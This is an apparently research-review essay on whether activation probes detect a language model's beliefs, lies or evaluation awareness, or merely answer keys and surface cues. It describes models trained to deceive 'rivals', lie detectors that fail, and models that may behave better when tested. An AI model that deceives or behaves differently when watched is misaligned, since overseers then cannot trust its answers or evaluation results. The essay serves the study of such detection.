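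Some philosophers would leave misrepresentation off the list. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant for truth, since anything that represents truth values can assign a wrong one, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that misrepresentation by itself explains nothing. Even so, a probe must be able to show a false belief if it is to read beliefs. The essay *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* adds that the system must be wrong "by its own lights", independently of an interpreter's verdict, which is what an answer key provides. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) instead locates a mistake by an internal state's role in the computation. In its example, a network compares pairs of inputs, and an internal state treats two different inputs as the same, which helps explain why the network then outputs the wrong label.

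### What a human labeller would say

A probe could also learn the beliefs of the people who wrote the key. This worry is central to research on eliciting latent knowledge, a problem Christiano and colleagues posed in 2021. A model trained on human writing probably represents a good deal about what people think, so a classifier trained on human answers might learn to predict what a human labeller would say. Where the labeller's belief and the model's are both correct, this probe would give the same outputs as one for the model's own beliefs.

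Levinstein and Herrmann note that where the labeller is wrong, a probe might score higher by detecting that a statement is "commonly believed" or appears in many textbooks. They give as a possible case the statement that humans have five senses, which is open to dispute. It comes from the scientific facts dataset that Azaria and Mitchell compiled for an earlier probing study.

Some evidence suggests that probes can recover other people's points of view. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Zhu and colleagues with short stories in which a character may be mistaken. Linear probes could accurately decode both what was true in the story and what the character believed. Finding a belief in the activations therefore doesn't establish whose belief it is. The experiment doesn't show that probes trained on benchmarks follow the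 annotators, because the annotators' views aren't part of the prompt. Schouten and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily separate a model's beliefs from commonly held ones in their own experiments.

### Asking the model under neutral conditions

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a model's "default belief" as the stance its ordinary assistant persona takes consistently when it has no incentive to lie. The researchers sampled five answers to each question under the instruction "You are a helpful assistant". A lie is then a statement that contradicts the default belief, even if it suits a character the model is playing.

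They used this definition to test eight existing probes on 8,916 responses from three models, half of them given in the role of one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the simplest version of the test, the label can be predicted from the system prompt alone, because only the characters say false things. The researchers therefore added a second version, in which both the true and the false response follow the character's prompt. Many of the probes failed, particularly in the second version.

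To find out why, the researchers built three further datasets in which truth conflicts with something it normally accompanies. In one, the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeys it. In another, examples in the prompt make false answers more likely than true ones. In the third, the character privately holds a false belief but has no instruction to express it. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. A new probe, trained on elementary facts with some answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three.

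However, von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question on which the default answer disagreed with the ground truth, which would have excluded the Sydney statement. This was reasonable because they wanted to test whether probes recover knowledge that the model demonstrably has. But the default belief and the key give the same label on all the remaining questions, so the study can distinguish a probe that follows the default belief from one that follows the character, but not from one that follows the key.

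Other research on lying has a similar restriction. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains lie detectors on Liars' Bench, which counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. A model that sincerely repeats a common error isn't lying by this definition, so the dataset doesn't test whether a probe can recognise false beliefs.

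### Looking at what the model does next

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, compared a probe's output with whether a model retracts an answer it has just given, a behaviour that doesn't depend on the answer key. They gave three models their own wrong answers to questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City" and let them continue writing. They kept only wrong answers that the model contradicted elsewhere. For example, a model that had answered "Hillary Clinton" had to give a different birthplace when asked directly where she was born. The models still retracted only 1.5% to 25.8% of these answers, depending on the model and dataset.

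Yang and Jia trained the probe on a separate set of 2,400 correct and incorrect answers to questions from three public quiz datasets. On the models' own answers, the probe's score predicted retraction better than it predicted correctness. When the probe scored a wrong answer as correct, the model tended not to retract it. They then shifted the activation at the answer's last token along the difference between the average activations for correct and incorrect quiz answers. Shifting it towards "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70% of the time, and shifting it towards "correct" reduced retractions to almost none.

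The probe was still trained on answer keys, but a shared key can't explain its agreement with retraction, because the key for the politician question doesn't determine whether the model will retract its answer. A separate language model identified the retractions, and it matched human judgments on 77 of 80 examples. The state the probe reads may be closer to error detection than to belief, although a measure of uncertainty predicted retraction much less well than the probe did.

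The study also suggests that what a model holds true can vary with the question. The same model rejects the Clinton answer when asked about her birthplace, but appears to accept it while answering the original question. Yang and Jia call this apparent acceptance a "momentary belief", as distinct from the model's stored knowledge. If a probe's output differs from the key on such an item, the probe could be reading the momentary belief correctly, even though the model has the right information stored.

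Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, asked whether playing a historical figure changes a model's beliefs or only its words. They compared false statements the figure would have accepted, such as Darwin on the luminiferous ether, with false statements the figure would have rejected. An answer key marks both kinds false, so a difference in how their probe scores change can't come from their truth labels. They scaled the probe scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They also used two behavioural tests to check whether the model defends the claim when challenged and whether it reasons from it later.

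The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B under three kinds of additional training. The third is called emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. The claims in this case are false statements on a range of topics, and the probe's rise occurs on those that deny or endorse historical atrocities.

| Training | Rise in probe score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
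|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Deeper character training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first row is consistent with a model that plays a part without believing it, and all three measures agree. In the other two rows the measures disagree, since character training produced the most stubborn defence but less than half the rise in the probe's score. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for the probe and behavioural results together, and warn that the probe may track something else, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

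In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors more strictly, using 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, and verified those beliefs from the models' written reasoning. Detectors that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on ordinary prompted lies. He concluded that current lie detectors "cannot support high-confidence claims about model beliefs".

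### Well-known facts

A defender of probes trained on the answer key can reply that the difference between the key and the model's beliefs matters little for facts that every capable model knows. "Paris is in France" appears so often in training text that the key and the model's belief almost certainly agree, so training a probe on one amounts to training it on the other. This reply is reasonable. Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition relies on the same idea, and it is why Marks and Tegmark built some of their datasets from simple, uncontroversial statements.

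The reply is weakest for claims of hidden knowledge, where researchers most want to use the probe. These claims concern items that the model answers incorrectly, and nobody can assume that the model believes the key's answer on those items. Researchers could train the probe on easy facts and apply it to hard ones, but they would then have to show that the probe had learned to detect belief rather than a property such as "true and easy to verify online", which has the same labels on easy facts. Contested questions, such as whether a higher minimum wage increases unemployment, have no agreed key for checking whether the probe transfers.

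Context can distort a probe's scores even when the model knows the fact. Schouten and colleagues measured how probe scores for a statement changed when they put other sentences before it. Relevant sentences changed the scores, as they should, but so did unrelated sentences and strings of random characters. A probe may therefore classify a statement differently on its own than inside a benchmark prompt, although the key gives both the same label.

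## When two possible targets carry the same labels

If researchers train a probe only on items that the model answers correctly, the key's answer and the model's own answer are the same on every item. Two candidate labels that agree on every training example are aliased, a term from the statistical design of experiments. The probe may track the key's answer, the model's answer, or a mixture of the two. Testing it on more items of the same kind cannot show which of these it tracks, because the labels agree on those items as well. The same aliasing occurred in von Klinski and colleagues' tests of lie detectors, which covered only questions on which the model's default belief matched the key.

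### A game with a secret bit

Jayabahu built a game that lets researchers pull such labels apart. Each trial has four steps:

1. The system prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1.
2. A user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit.
3. The user also gives a code for the reply, such as "L" for 0 and "K" for 1. The letters and their meanings change at random from trial to trial.
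4. The model replies with one letter. It should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

Every trial has four labels. The truth label is the secret bit. The prescribed answer is the bit that the model should report, which is the true one for an ally and the opposite for a rival. The letter label records whether the prescribed letter is alphabetically the first (0) or second (1) of the pair. The emitted answer is the bit that the model's actual reply stands for, so it depends on the model. Four invented trials show how the other three labels relate:

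| Speaker | Code | Truth | Prescribed answer | Letter label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ally | L = 0, K = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 (K) |
| ally | D = 0, R = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 (D) |
| rival | L = 0, K = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (L) |
| rival | D = 0, R = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 (R) |

Truth and the prescribed answer have the same labels on ally trials and opposite labels on rival trials. Without the random code, the model would reply with the digit itself, and the letter label would match the prescribed answer on every trial.

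Jayabahu trained linear probes on the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the reply. He trained the ally-fitted probe only on ally trials, following the common practice of training a truth probe where the model is expected to be truthful. He trained the mixed-fitted probe on ally and rival trials, both with truth labels. He then tested both probes on held-out rival trials.

### Why the two AUROCs sum to one

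On ally trials, truth and the prescribed answer are the same list of zeros and ones, so training on either list produces the same probe. Let *s*₁ be its score on a randomly chosen rival trial whose bit is 1, and *s*₀ its score on one whose bit is 0. Counting ties as one half, its AUROC against truth is

P(s₁ > s₀) + ½P(s₁ = s₀)

On rival trials the prescribed answer is 1 exactly when the bit is 0, so the positive and negative items change places. The AUROC against the prescribed answer is therefore

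P(s₀ > s₁) + ½P(s₁ = s₀)

The AUROCs for truth and for the prescribed answer add up to 1, because in each compared pair one score is higher or the two tie. An AUROC of 0.1 for truth therefore means an AUROC of 0.9 for the prescribed answer.

If a supposed truth probe actually detected the prescribed answer, it would score below chance on a deceptive model whether or not the truth was still in the activations. Deception researchers could therefore mistake the low score for evidence that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

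### What the probes scored

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model, to play the game. By the end of each of three training runs, the model answered falsely on every rival trial. At the last layer, the ally-fitted probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit, so it ranked the rival trials almost perfectly backwards. The mixed-fitted probe scored 1.000 on the same activations in all three runs, so the true bit was still decodable, although someone who saw only the ally-fitted probe's score might have concluded otherwise.

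The mixed-fitted probe can't have succeeded just by combining the speaker's role with the prescribed answer. Any weighted sum *f* of those two satisfies

f(ally, 1) + f(rival, 0) = f(ally, 0) + f(rival, 1)

The true bit is 1 in the two cases on the left and 0 in the two on the right. No such sum can score both cases on the left above both on the right, so the activations must carry something more than the role and the prescribed answer. But Jayabahu did not keep the mixed-fitted probe's AUROCs on held-out ally trials, so the results don't establish that one probe works for both kinds of speaker.

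Two other models show that aliasing makes inversion possible but doesn't force it. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, trained on the same game, answered falsely on 46.5% and 53.5% of rival trials because each had learned to give every rival the same bit rather than the false one. Llama always answered 1, so its answer was true when the bit was 1 and false when it was 0. The ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth on these models. A probe that followed the prescribed answer would have inverted here too, so these probes were tracking something closer to the true bit. When Jayabahu retrained Llama with different settings, it learned to deceive rivals reliably, and the ally-fitted probe fell to 0.056.

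The reliable deceivers give the prescribed answer, so we can't tell whether an inverted probe tracks the answer the model gives or the one it was meant to give. Trials on which the model gives a different answer would distinguish the two, but Jayabahu doesn't report that comparison.

The experiment has several other limits, most of which he points out. He trained the mixed-fitted probe on about 700 examples and the ally-fitted probe on about 350, so separating the labels may not account for the whole improvement. Mixed fitting also needs labelled examples of deception, which researchers may not have for a model they haven't yet caught deceiving. He also tried steering, pushing the activations along a probe's direction, but the results did not settle whether the model uses the bit.

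The most serious limit is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of the input. Jayabahu tested this with a version where the model had to infer the bit, for instance from the lengths of two queues and a rule for comparing them. In Gemma, a mixed-fitted probe could read a stated bit by layer 4. On the inferred bit, it stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, which is evidence against simple copying. But the model in this test was following an instruction to deceive, and it played less reliably. Three attempts failed to train a model by reward to deceive only rivals about an inferred bit.

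### Affirmative and negated statements

The same problem had already appeared with ordinary factual statements. Levinstein and Herrmann had found that probes trained on sets with few negations did badly on negated facts. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained such failures with two directions in the activations. They approximated the activation for a statement on a given topic as

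a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the average activation for that topic's affirmative or negated statements, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G points from false to true for both kinds. The vector t_P also points towards the true statements when they are affirmative, but towards the false ones when they are negated.

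If all the training statements are affirmative, *p* is always +1, so τ and τ·p are aliased. The difference between true and false statements then lies along t_G + t_P. On negated statements it lies along t_G − t_P. A probe that uses the sum as its direction therefore separates true from false negated statements by an amount proportional to

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

It ranks them correctly if t_G is the longer vector and backwards if t_P is longer. In LLaMA3-8B, t_G had an AUROC close to 1 on both affirmative and negated statements, while t_P had an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. As in the game, training on cases where the labels differ fixed the problem. A standard linear probe trained on both kinds of statement correctly classified 94.6% of statements on topics it had not seen.

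Later studies found that the failure depends on the model and the layer. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as success. By that standard, the probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B but succeeded on all six for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* examined every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones between layers 4 and 10, but ranked them well in the middle layers.

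At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues studied, each explained about 33%, and t_G dominated in later layers. Their two directions may describe a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed feature of how it represents truth. Both properties had the same training labels at every layer, so labels alone don't determine which one a probe will track.

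### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers often compare prompts or stages of training by fitting a new probe to each one. If the candidate properties share the same labels, each probe may pick up a different mixture of them, and this can make the scores differ.

Jayabahu measured this with 15 versions of an instruction telling Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals. The model's weights did not change. He fitted one probe on the ally trials of a reference version, froze it, and applied it to the other 14. He also refitted a probe on the ally trials of each version. On rival trials, the refitted probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which suggests some wordings inverted the model's representation of the bit. The frozen probe's AUROC never fell below 0.875.

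The gap was largest on one version, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both probes classified every held-out ally trial of that version correctly, so either would have passed the usual check on held-out data.

Fitting conditions can strongly affect a probe's performance. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 2,000 probes for detecting deception, the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, more than the choice of training data or layer did.

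Freezing a probe isn't always better, since a frozen probe may not suit the new condition. When Jayabahu applied mixed-fitted probes from the stated-bit game to the inferred bit, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282 on the reward-trained Gemma model. Probes refitted on the inferred-bit task reached 1.000. He recommends reporting both frozen and refitted scores before attributing a difference to the model's representations.

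### How many benchmark items separate the targets

In an ordinary benchmark, the prescribed answer to every item is the correct one, so truth and the prescribed answer have the same labels. To separate them, researchers would have to add a context in which the prescribed answer is false, as Jayabahu did. For a similar purpose, other researchers have fine-tuned "quirky" models to answer falsely in one context.

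The model's answer is easier to separate from the key, because the two differ wherever the model is wrong. If a model scores 95% on 1,000 yes/no questions, they differ on 50. A probe that detected only the answer the model was about to give, and not the truth, would also score 95% against the key. Evidence that a probe follows the key and not the model's answer can come only from the 50 questions the model got wrong, and a 30% test set would contain only about 15 of them.

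Jayabahu's rule is that a dataset needs about *n*/(1 − *p*) items, where *p* is the share of items on which two labels agree and *n* is the minimum number of items on which they must differ for the test. The table applies this rule to a yes/no benchmark, using his minimum of *n* = 25.

| Model's score | Differing items per 1,000 | Of these, in a 30% test set | Total test items needed for 25 that differ |
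|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 250 | 75 | 100 |
| 90% | 100 | 30 | 250 |
| 95% | 50 | 15 | 500 |
| 99% | 10 | 3 | 2,500 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | impossible |

Twenty-five items is a low minimum. If a probe matched the key on 15 of 25 such items, the 95% confidence interval for its true match rate would run from about 41% to 77%, so the probe could be following either label. If it matched on 9 of 15, which is also 60%, the interval would widen to about 36% to 80%.

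Errors in the key make the two targets harder to tell apart because they are concentrated among the items where the key and the model's output differ. If the key is wrong on 10 of the 1,000 questions and the model answers those 10 correctly, they make up a fifth of the 50 differing items. On those 10, a probe that tracks the truth matches the model's output instead of the key, so it appears to be reading the output.

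Researchers can also look for disagreement between two models' correctness labels. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) compared probes on a model's own activations with probes on another model's. They separately analysed the items on which the two models' labels differed, about 20% of the data.

### Correctness and self-judgement

In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) deliberately collected a different kind of conflict, in which the two candidate targets were whether a model's answer is correct and whether the model judges it to be correct. Four models answered mathematics problems and questions about film actors, eight times per question. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu took one of each and asked the model whether it believed each one. Lu kept only the pairs in which both judgements were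 confident. For each combination of model and subject, there were between 249 and 2,146 conflicts, which were either correct answers that the model rejected or wrong answers that it endorsed.

Lu then built a simple probe from the difference between the average activations for correct and incorrect answers, without using the model's judgements. He fitted it on one subject and tested it on the conflicts from the other. In all eight tests, its scores tended to follow the model's judgement rather than correctness, ranking the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected correct ones (AUROC 0.567 to 0.874 for that order).

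In Lu's experiments, separating the labels did not produce a correctness direction that transferred between subjects. Lu used all four combinations of correctness and judgement to estimate a direction for each property, then tested each direction on the other subject. The judgement direction predicted judgements with AUROCs from 0.572 to 0.928, but the correctness direction predicted correctness below chance every time, at 0.167 to 0.441. Results on two public benchmarks, MMLU and TruthfulQA, were similar. In Jayabahu's game the right answer was always available in the prompt, whereas a model that endorses a wrong answer about a film may have no better answer stored. Lu also tested only average differences, so a different type of probe might do better. Because the conflicts were selected for confident judgements, they are weak evidence of how often such cases arise in ordinary use.

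The inversion may even be the right result for a claim about what the model holds true, since a probe that accurately read the model's verdicts would rank the endorsed wrong answers above the correct ones.

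## When the answer key can be predicted without the model's internals

A probe can pick up patterns in the wording that predict the answer key, whether or not the model works out the answers, as in the earlier example of questions containing "always". To check for this, researchers train a surface baseline on the same labels, using only the text and none of the activations of the model under study.

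### What activations add to the text

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, express the requirement as an inequality. Let H stand for the activations, Y for the label and S for the surface of the text, such as its words, length and sentiment. The activations tell us something beyond the surface only if

I(H; Y | S) > 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which is the uncertainty about the label once we know S, minus the uncertainty once we know both S and H.

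If 50 of 100 questions have the answer "yes", and the word "ever" appears in all 50 and in none of the others, our uncertainty about the answer to a random question is 1 bit, as with a coin toss. Once we know whether the question contains "ever", the uncertainty is zero, so the activations can't reduce it further and I(H; Y | S) = 0. A probe could still have an AUROC of 1, whether the activations represent the correct answers or only the presence of "ever". If the word predicted the right answer on only 80 of the 100 questions, 0.72 bits of uncertainty would remain, and activations that determined every answer would remove all of it.

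A model computes its activations from the text, so if S were the complete text, the activations could add nothing and the quantity would be zero for every probe. S therefore has to be a limited description of the text, such as a list of word counts. When the text includes an answer that the model wrote, S should also cover that answer's length and phrasing.

Researchers usually compare the probe's AUROC with that of the best surface baseline instead of estimating how much the model's internals add to prediction from surface features. This comparison is only a rough guide, because a probe and a baseline with equal AUROCs may be right on different items, in which case combining them would improve the prediction. A probe can also beat a baseline simply because the baseline uses the wrong features.

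### An audit of compliance benchmarks

Sadhu and colleagues applied this test to detectors for violations of written rules. For example, a rule might require a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and a case might describe data kept for 400 days. Their probe used the difference between the average activations for compliant and violating cases, mostly in Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model. Their main surface baseline was a bag-of-words model, which uses the words in a text but ignores their order.

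Each case in OmniCompliance, the study's main benchmark, has a rule, a scenario and a field that states the outcome, such as a fine for privacy violations. The outcome reveals the label, but removing it and refitting the probe lowered the average AUROC over 20 regulatory domains only from 0.968 to 0.952. The scenarios also contained many clues to the label, since a bag-of-words model still reached 0.896 without the outcome.

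They then compared the probe with bag-of-words models on six more public benchmarks. They call a benchmark degenerate if the bag-of-words model scores high and the probe doesn't significantly beat it.

| Benchmark | Bag of words | Probe | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaBench | 0.982 | 0.784 | degenerate |
| AIReg-Bench | 0.957 | 0.943 | degenerate |
| SafePyramid | over 0.90 | 0.871 | degenerate |
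| OmniCompliance | 0.896 | 0.952 | degenerate |
| CompliBench | 0.879 | 0.700 | borderline |
| FlexBench | 0.802 | 0.832 | clean |
| IFEval | 0.574 | 0.628 | clean |

Sadhu and colleagues summarise this by saying that a bag-of-words model can solve four of the seven benchmarks without seeing the rule, but three of those four results need qualification. On SafePyramid, the successful model saw only the rule, and a model that saw only the conversation scored exactly 0.500. SafePyramid's labels depend heavily on which rule the question is about. The DynaBench figure comes from cross-validation within the test set, but the same kind of model did little better than chance when trained on the benchmark's own training set.

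On OmniCompliance, the probe beat the bag-of-words model but narrowly failed a stricter test that the researchers had set in advance. It had to beat the best of several simple baselines in at least 12 of the 20 domains, and it did so in 11. In 14 domains, the best baseline was a sentiment direction fitted on film reviews. Much of what the probe detects may therefore be how bad a scenario sounds.

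The clearest case is AIReg-Bench, where human experts labelled the documents, yet word counts from the documents alone predict the labels almost perfectly. Sadhu and colleagues attribute this to the documents' writers, who apparently knew the intended outcome in advance, which affected their style. IFEval has much weaker surface cues, probably because a program determines its labels by checking whether a response follows instructions. But the probe did poorly there too, and did not beat a simple count of formal features in any of seven categories.

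A compliance label should depend on both the rule and the scenario. To test this, the researchers changed the rules in OmniCompliance and refitted the probe each time. Its AUROC was 0.952 with the correct rule and 0.955 when they deleted the rule, shuffled it or substituted one from another domain. With the rule but no scenario, it fell to 0.563. Removing the rule raised the bag-of-words model's AUROC from 0.896 to 0.931. Predicting these labels therefore doesn't require the rule, but we can't tell whether the probe would use a rule if the answer depended on it.

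### Crossing rules with scenarios

The researchers needed scenarios whose labels change with the rule. They began with 208 pairs, each combining one scenario with a permissive rule and a prohibitive one. The original probe was at chance on these pairs, but a linear probe trained on them reached 0.874, compared with 0.71 for a surface baseline based on simple cues in the rules. The activations therefore seemed to add a good deal, but the prohibitive rule always made the scenario a violation, so a probe could succeed by detecting prohibitions without using the scenario.

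Their crossed design removes this shortcut. Each of 200 templates has two rules and two scenarios, which combine into four cases. In one template, one rule lets a bank apply simplified checks to dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000. The other rule swaps the limits. Both scenarios concern a dormant account holding $2,500.

| Rule | Retail account | Institutional account |
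|---|---|---|
| Retail limit $1,000, institutional limit $5,000 | violation | compliant |
| Retail limit $5,000, institutional limit $1,000 | compliant | violation |

Each rule and each scenario appears once with each label, so neither predicts the label alone. A weighted sum of separate clues from the two doesn't predict it either, for the same reason that no weighted sum of the speaker's role and the prescribed answer could recover the secret bit in Jayabahu's game. A predictor has to identify the type of account, find the limit for that type and compare it with the balance. Bag-of-words models scored exactly 0.500, whether their input was the rule, the scenario or both.

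For Llama-3.2-1B, the apparent success on the earlier pairs disappeared:

| Probe | One scenario, two rules | Crossed rules and scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe, trained on OmniCompliance | 0.502 | 0.501 |
| Linear probe, trained on the new cases | 0.874 | 0.507 |
| Small neural network, trained on the new cases | 0.887 | 0.501 |

Larger models did somewhat better. The best probe, a small neural network on the activations of Qwen3-8B, reached 0.670 and classified all four cases correctly in 11.0% of templates, compared with 6.25% for guessing. So Qwen3-8B's activations carry some information about how the rule applies to the scenario, though far less than one would infer from the 0.95 on OmniCompliance.

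Detectors that don't use a probe had the same problem. Latent Policy Guard, a language model built to judge cases against a rule supplied by the user, scored 0.535 on the crossed cases. It cited the right rule from a list in 91% to 95% of cases. But when the researchers replaced the violated rule with one that permitted the same conduct, it changed its verdict in only 7.1% of the cases it had flagged.

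### Probes for evaluation awareness

A model has evaluation awareness if it detects when it is being tested. If a model behaves better during tests, its scores will not predict its behaviour in ordinary use, so researchers have looked for signs of this awareness in activations. The prompts are labelled "test" or "deployment", and the obvious surface cue is that test prompts are recognisable as tests from their text.

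*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, a 2025 study of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, selected six probes from 480 by their scores on part of the SAD benchmark. The researchers built each probe from the difference between two average activations. For the probe they used most, they asked the model whether it was being evaluated and gave it two ready-made answers, "(A) Yes" and "(B) No". They subtracted the average activation at the "No" answers from the average at the "Yes" answers. To classify a new prompt, they measured how far each token's activation lay along this direction, averaged the results and applied a threshold, also chosen using the SAD questions.

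The six selected probes had AUROCs between 0.642 and 0.829 on those questions. The yes/no probe scored 0.816, well above prompt length (0.584), a count of special characters (0.598) and random directions (0.517). The researchers concluded that it had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness. When they applied it to prompts from four deception tests, it classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts as tests.

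Length and special characters are weak baselines, however. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, trained a bag-of-words model on the same part of SAD and got an AUROC of 0.993. The test items in that part are multiple-choice questions and the deployment items are real user requests, so words such as "choice" indicated a test, while "write" and "message" indicated deployment. Noël points out that the bag-of-words model can't be fairly compared with a probe built from other data, because it was trained on SAD labels. But the result does mean that almost any direction related to prompt format will separate the two classes, so a high score is weak evidence of awareness.

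Noël estimated how high a meaningless direction could score, using material that Manek released with a later study of evaluation awareness. Manek had computed a direction by averaging, over 204 questions, the difference between activations for two opposite answers. Noël reversed the sign of a random selection of these differences before averaging, so the result no longer pointed consistently from "deployment" to "test". The published measure is the AUROC's greatest distance from 0.5 at any layer, which gives even a meaningless direction many chances to score well. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published value was 0.190, while the meaningless directions averaged 0.220 or 0.203, depending on the prompt format. Across four models and two formats, the averages for meaningless directions were 70% to 116% of the published values.

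The result also depends on the wording of the prompts that define the direction. Noël combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and built a direction from each of the 36 combinations while keeping the tasks identical. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between a model's size and its score ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, depending on the combination. A researcher who used only one combination could therefore have concluded either that larger models are more aware of being tested or that they are less aware of it.

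Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated purpose from format with a crossed design of four datasets. Test prompts in benchmark format came from three standard benchmarks, and deployment prompts in free form came from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For the other two combinations, Devbunova took opening lines from a test of dialogue reasoning and had a language model rewrite ShareGPT requests as benchmark questions. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B was trained either on the usual contrast or on all four datasets. The table gives the share of prompts that it classified as tests:

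| Training data | Benchmark questions | Lines from a dialogue test | ShareGPT requests | ShareGPT requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and ShareGPT requests | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four datasets | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

In the first row, the probe follows format almost perfectly. Prompt length can't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and ShareGPT requests used for training. A formal tone can't explain it either, because rewriting the requests in academic prose without changing their structure had almost no effect.

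Devbunova takes the second row as a sign that a probe can learn a prompt's purpose once format no longer predicts it. But the test prompts came from the same four datasets as the training prompts, so the probe may have learned to recognise each dataset. An opening line from a dialogue gives little indication that anyone is testing the model, so the 100% score looks more like recognition of the source. Testing the probe on a fifth dataset would help to settle this. The first-row results also don't apply directly to the yes/no probe from the 2025 study, which was trained on the model's activations at two ready-made answers rather than on benchmark questions. However, some of the deployment prompts that it misclassified as tests resembled benchmark maths problems.

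### Giving the text the same classifier

Comparing a probe with a text model is fairer when both use the same labels, test items and type of classifier. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026) made such a comparison in *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* They tested whether knowledge questions produce recognisably different activations from reasoning questions. They took eight subjects of each type from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The knowledge subjects included anatomy and law, and the reasoning subjects included formal logic and statistics.

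The researchers tested the probe on subjects that were not in its training data. Otherwise it could have learned that anatomy questions count as knowledge without learning anything that knowledge questions have in common. They also calculated significance by subject, repeating the analysis for all 12,870 ways to divide the 16 subjects into two groups of eight. They chose the best layer again each time to account for the advantage of selecting a layer by its score.

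In five models with 7 to 31 billion parameters, the probes scored between 0.78 and 0.81 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives both classes equal weight, which was significantly better than for arbitrary divisions of the subjects. For the matched comparison, the researchers reduced the activations and the prompt's character sequences to 64 numbers each and trained the same linear classifier on each. The classifier scored only 0.017 to 0.070 higher on the activations, and none of the differences was significant. The researchers acknowledge that, with only 16 subjects, the test could have missed a moderate difference.

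### Reading another model's activations

Another language model is a much stronger surface baseline than a bag-of-words model, since it can pick up how difficult or obscure a question is without access to the model under study. *Masked by Consensus* uses this baseline for correctness labels. The study gave the same questions to three models of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and recorded their activations at the end of each question. It then trained probes on either a target model's activations or a peer's to predict whether the target would answer correctly.

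On the full test sets, the target's own activations gave no general advantage in predicting whether its answers were correct. Probes on Gemma's activations did somewhat better on Gemma's own factual answers, but Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside predictor of the other models' correctness, so they may simply be more informative about questions. For mathematics, an embedding model, which turns text into vectors and doesn't answer questions, did as well as the target's own activations.

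This doesn't rule out private information, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Any two of the three models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. A probe that perfectly predicted whether Gemma would answer a factual question correctly would therefore also be right about Llama on about 80% of the questions, even if it used no information about Llama. It would be wrong about Llama on the rest, so the researchers also tested the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

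The researchers trained the probes on all items and restricted only the test to disagreement items, where one model is right and the other wrong. On these items, the label for the target, Llama, is always the reverse of the label for its peer, Gemma. A probe trained only on them could use Gemma's activations to predict whether Gemma will succeed, then predict the opposite for Llama. Its predictions would make it seem that Gemma's activations contain information about Llama.

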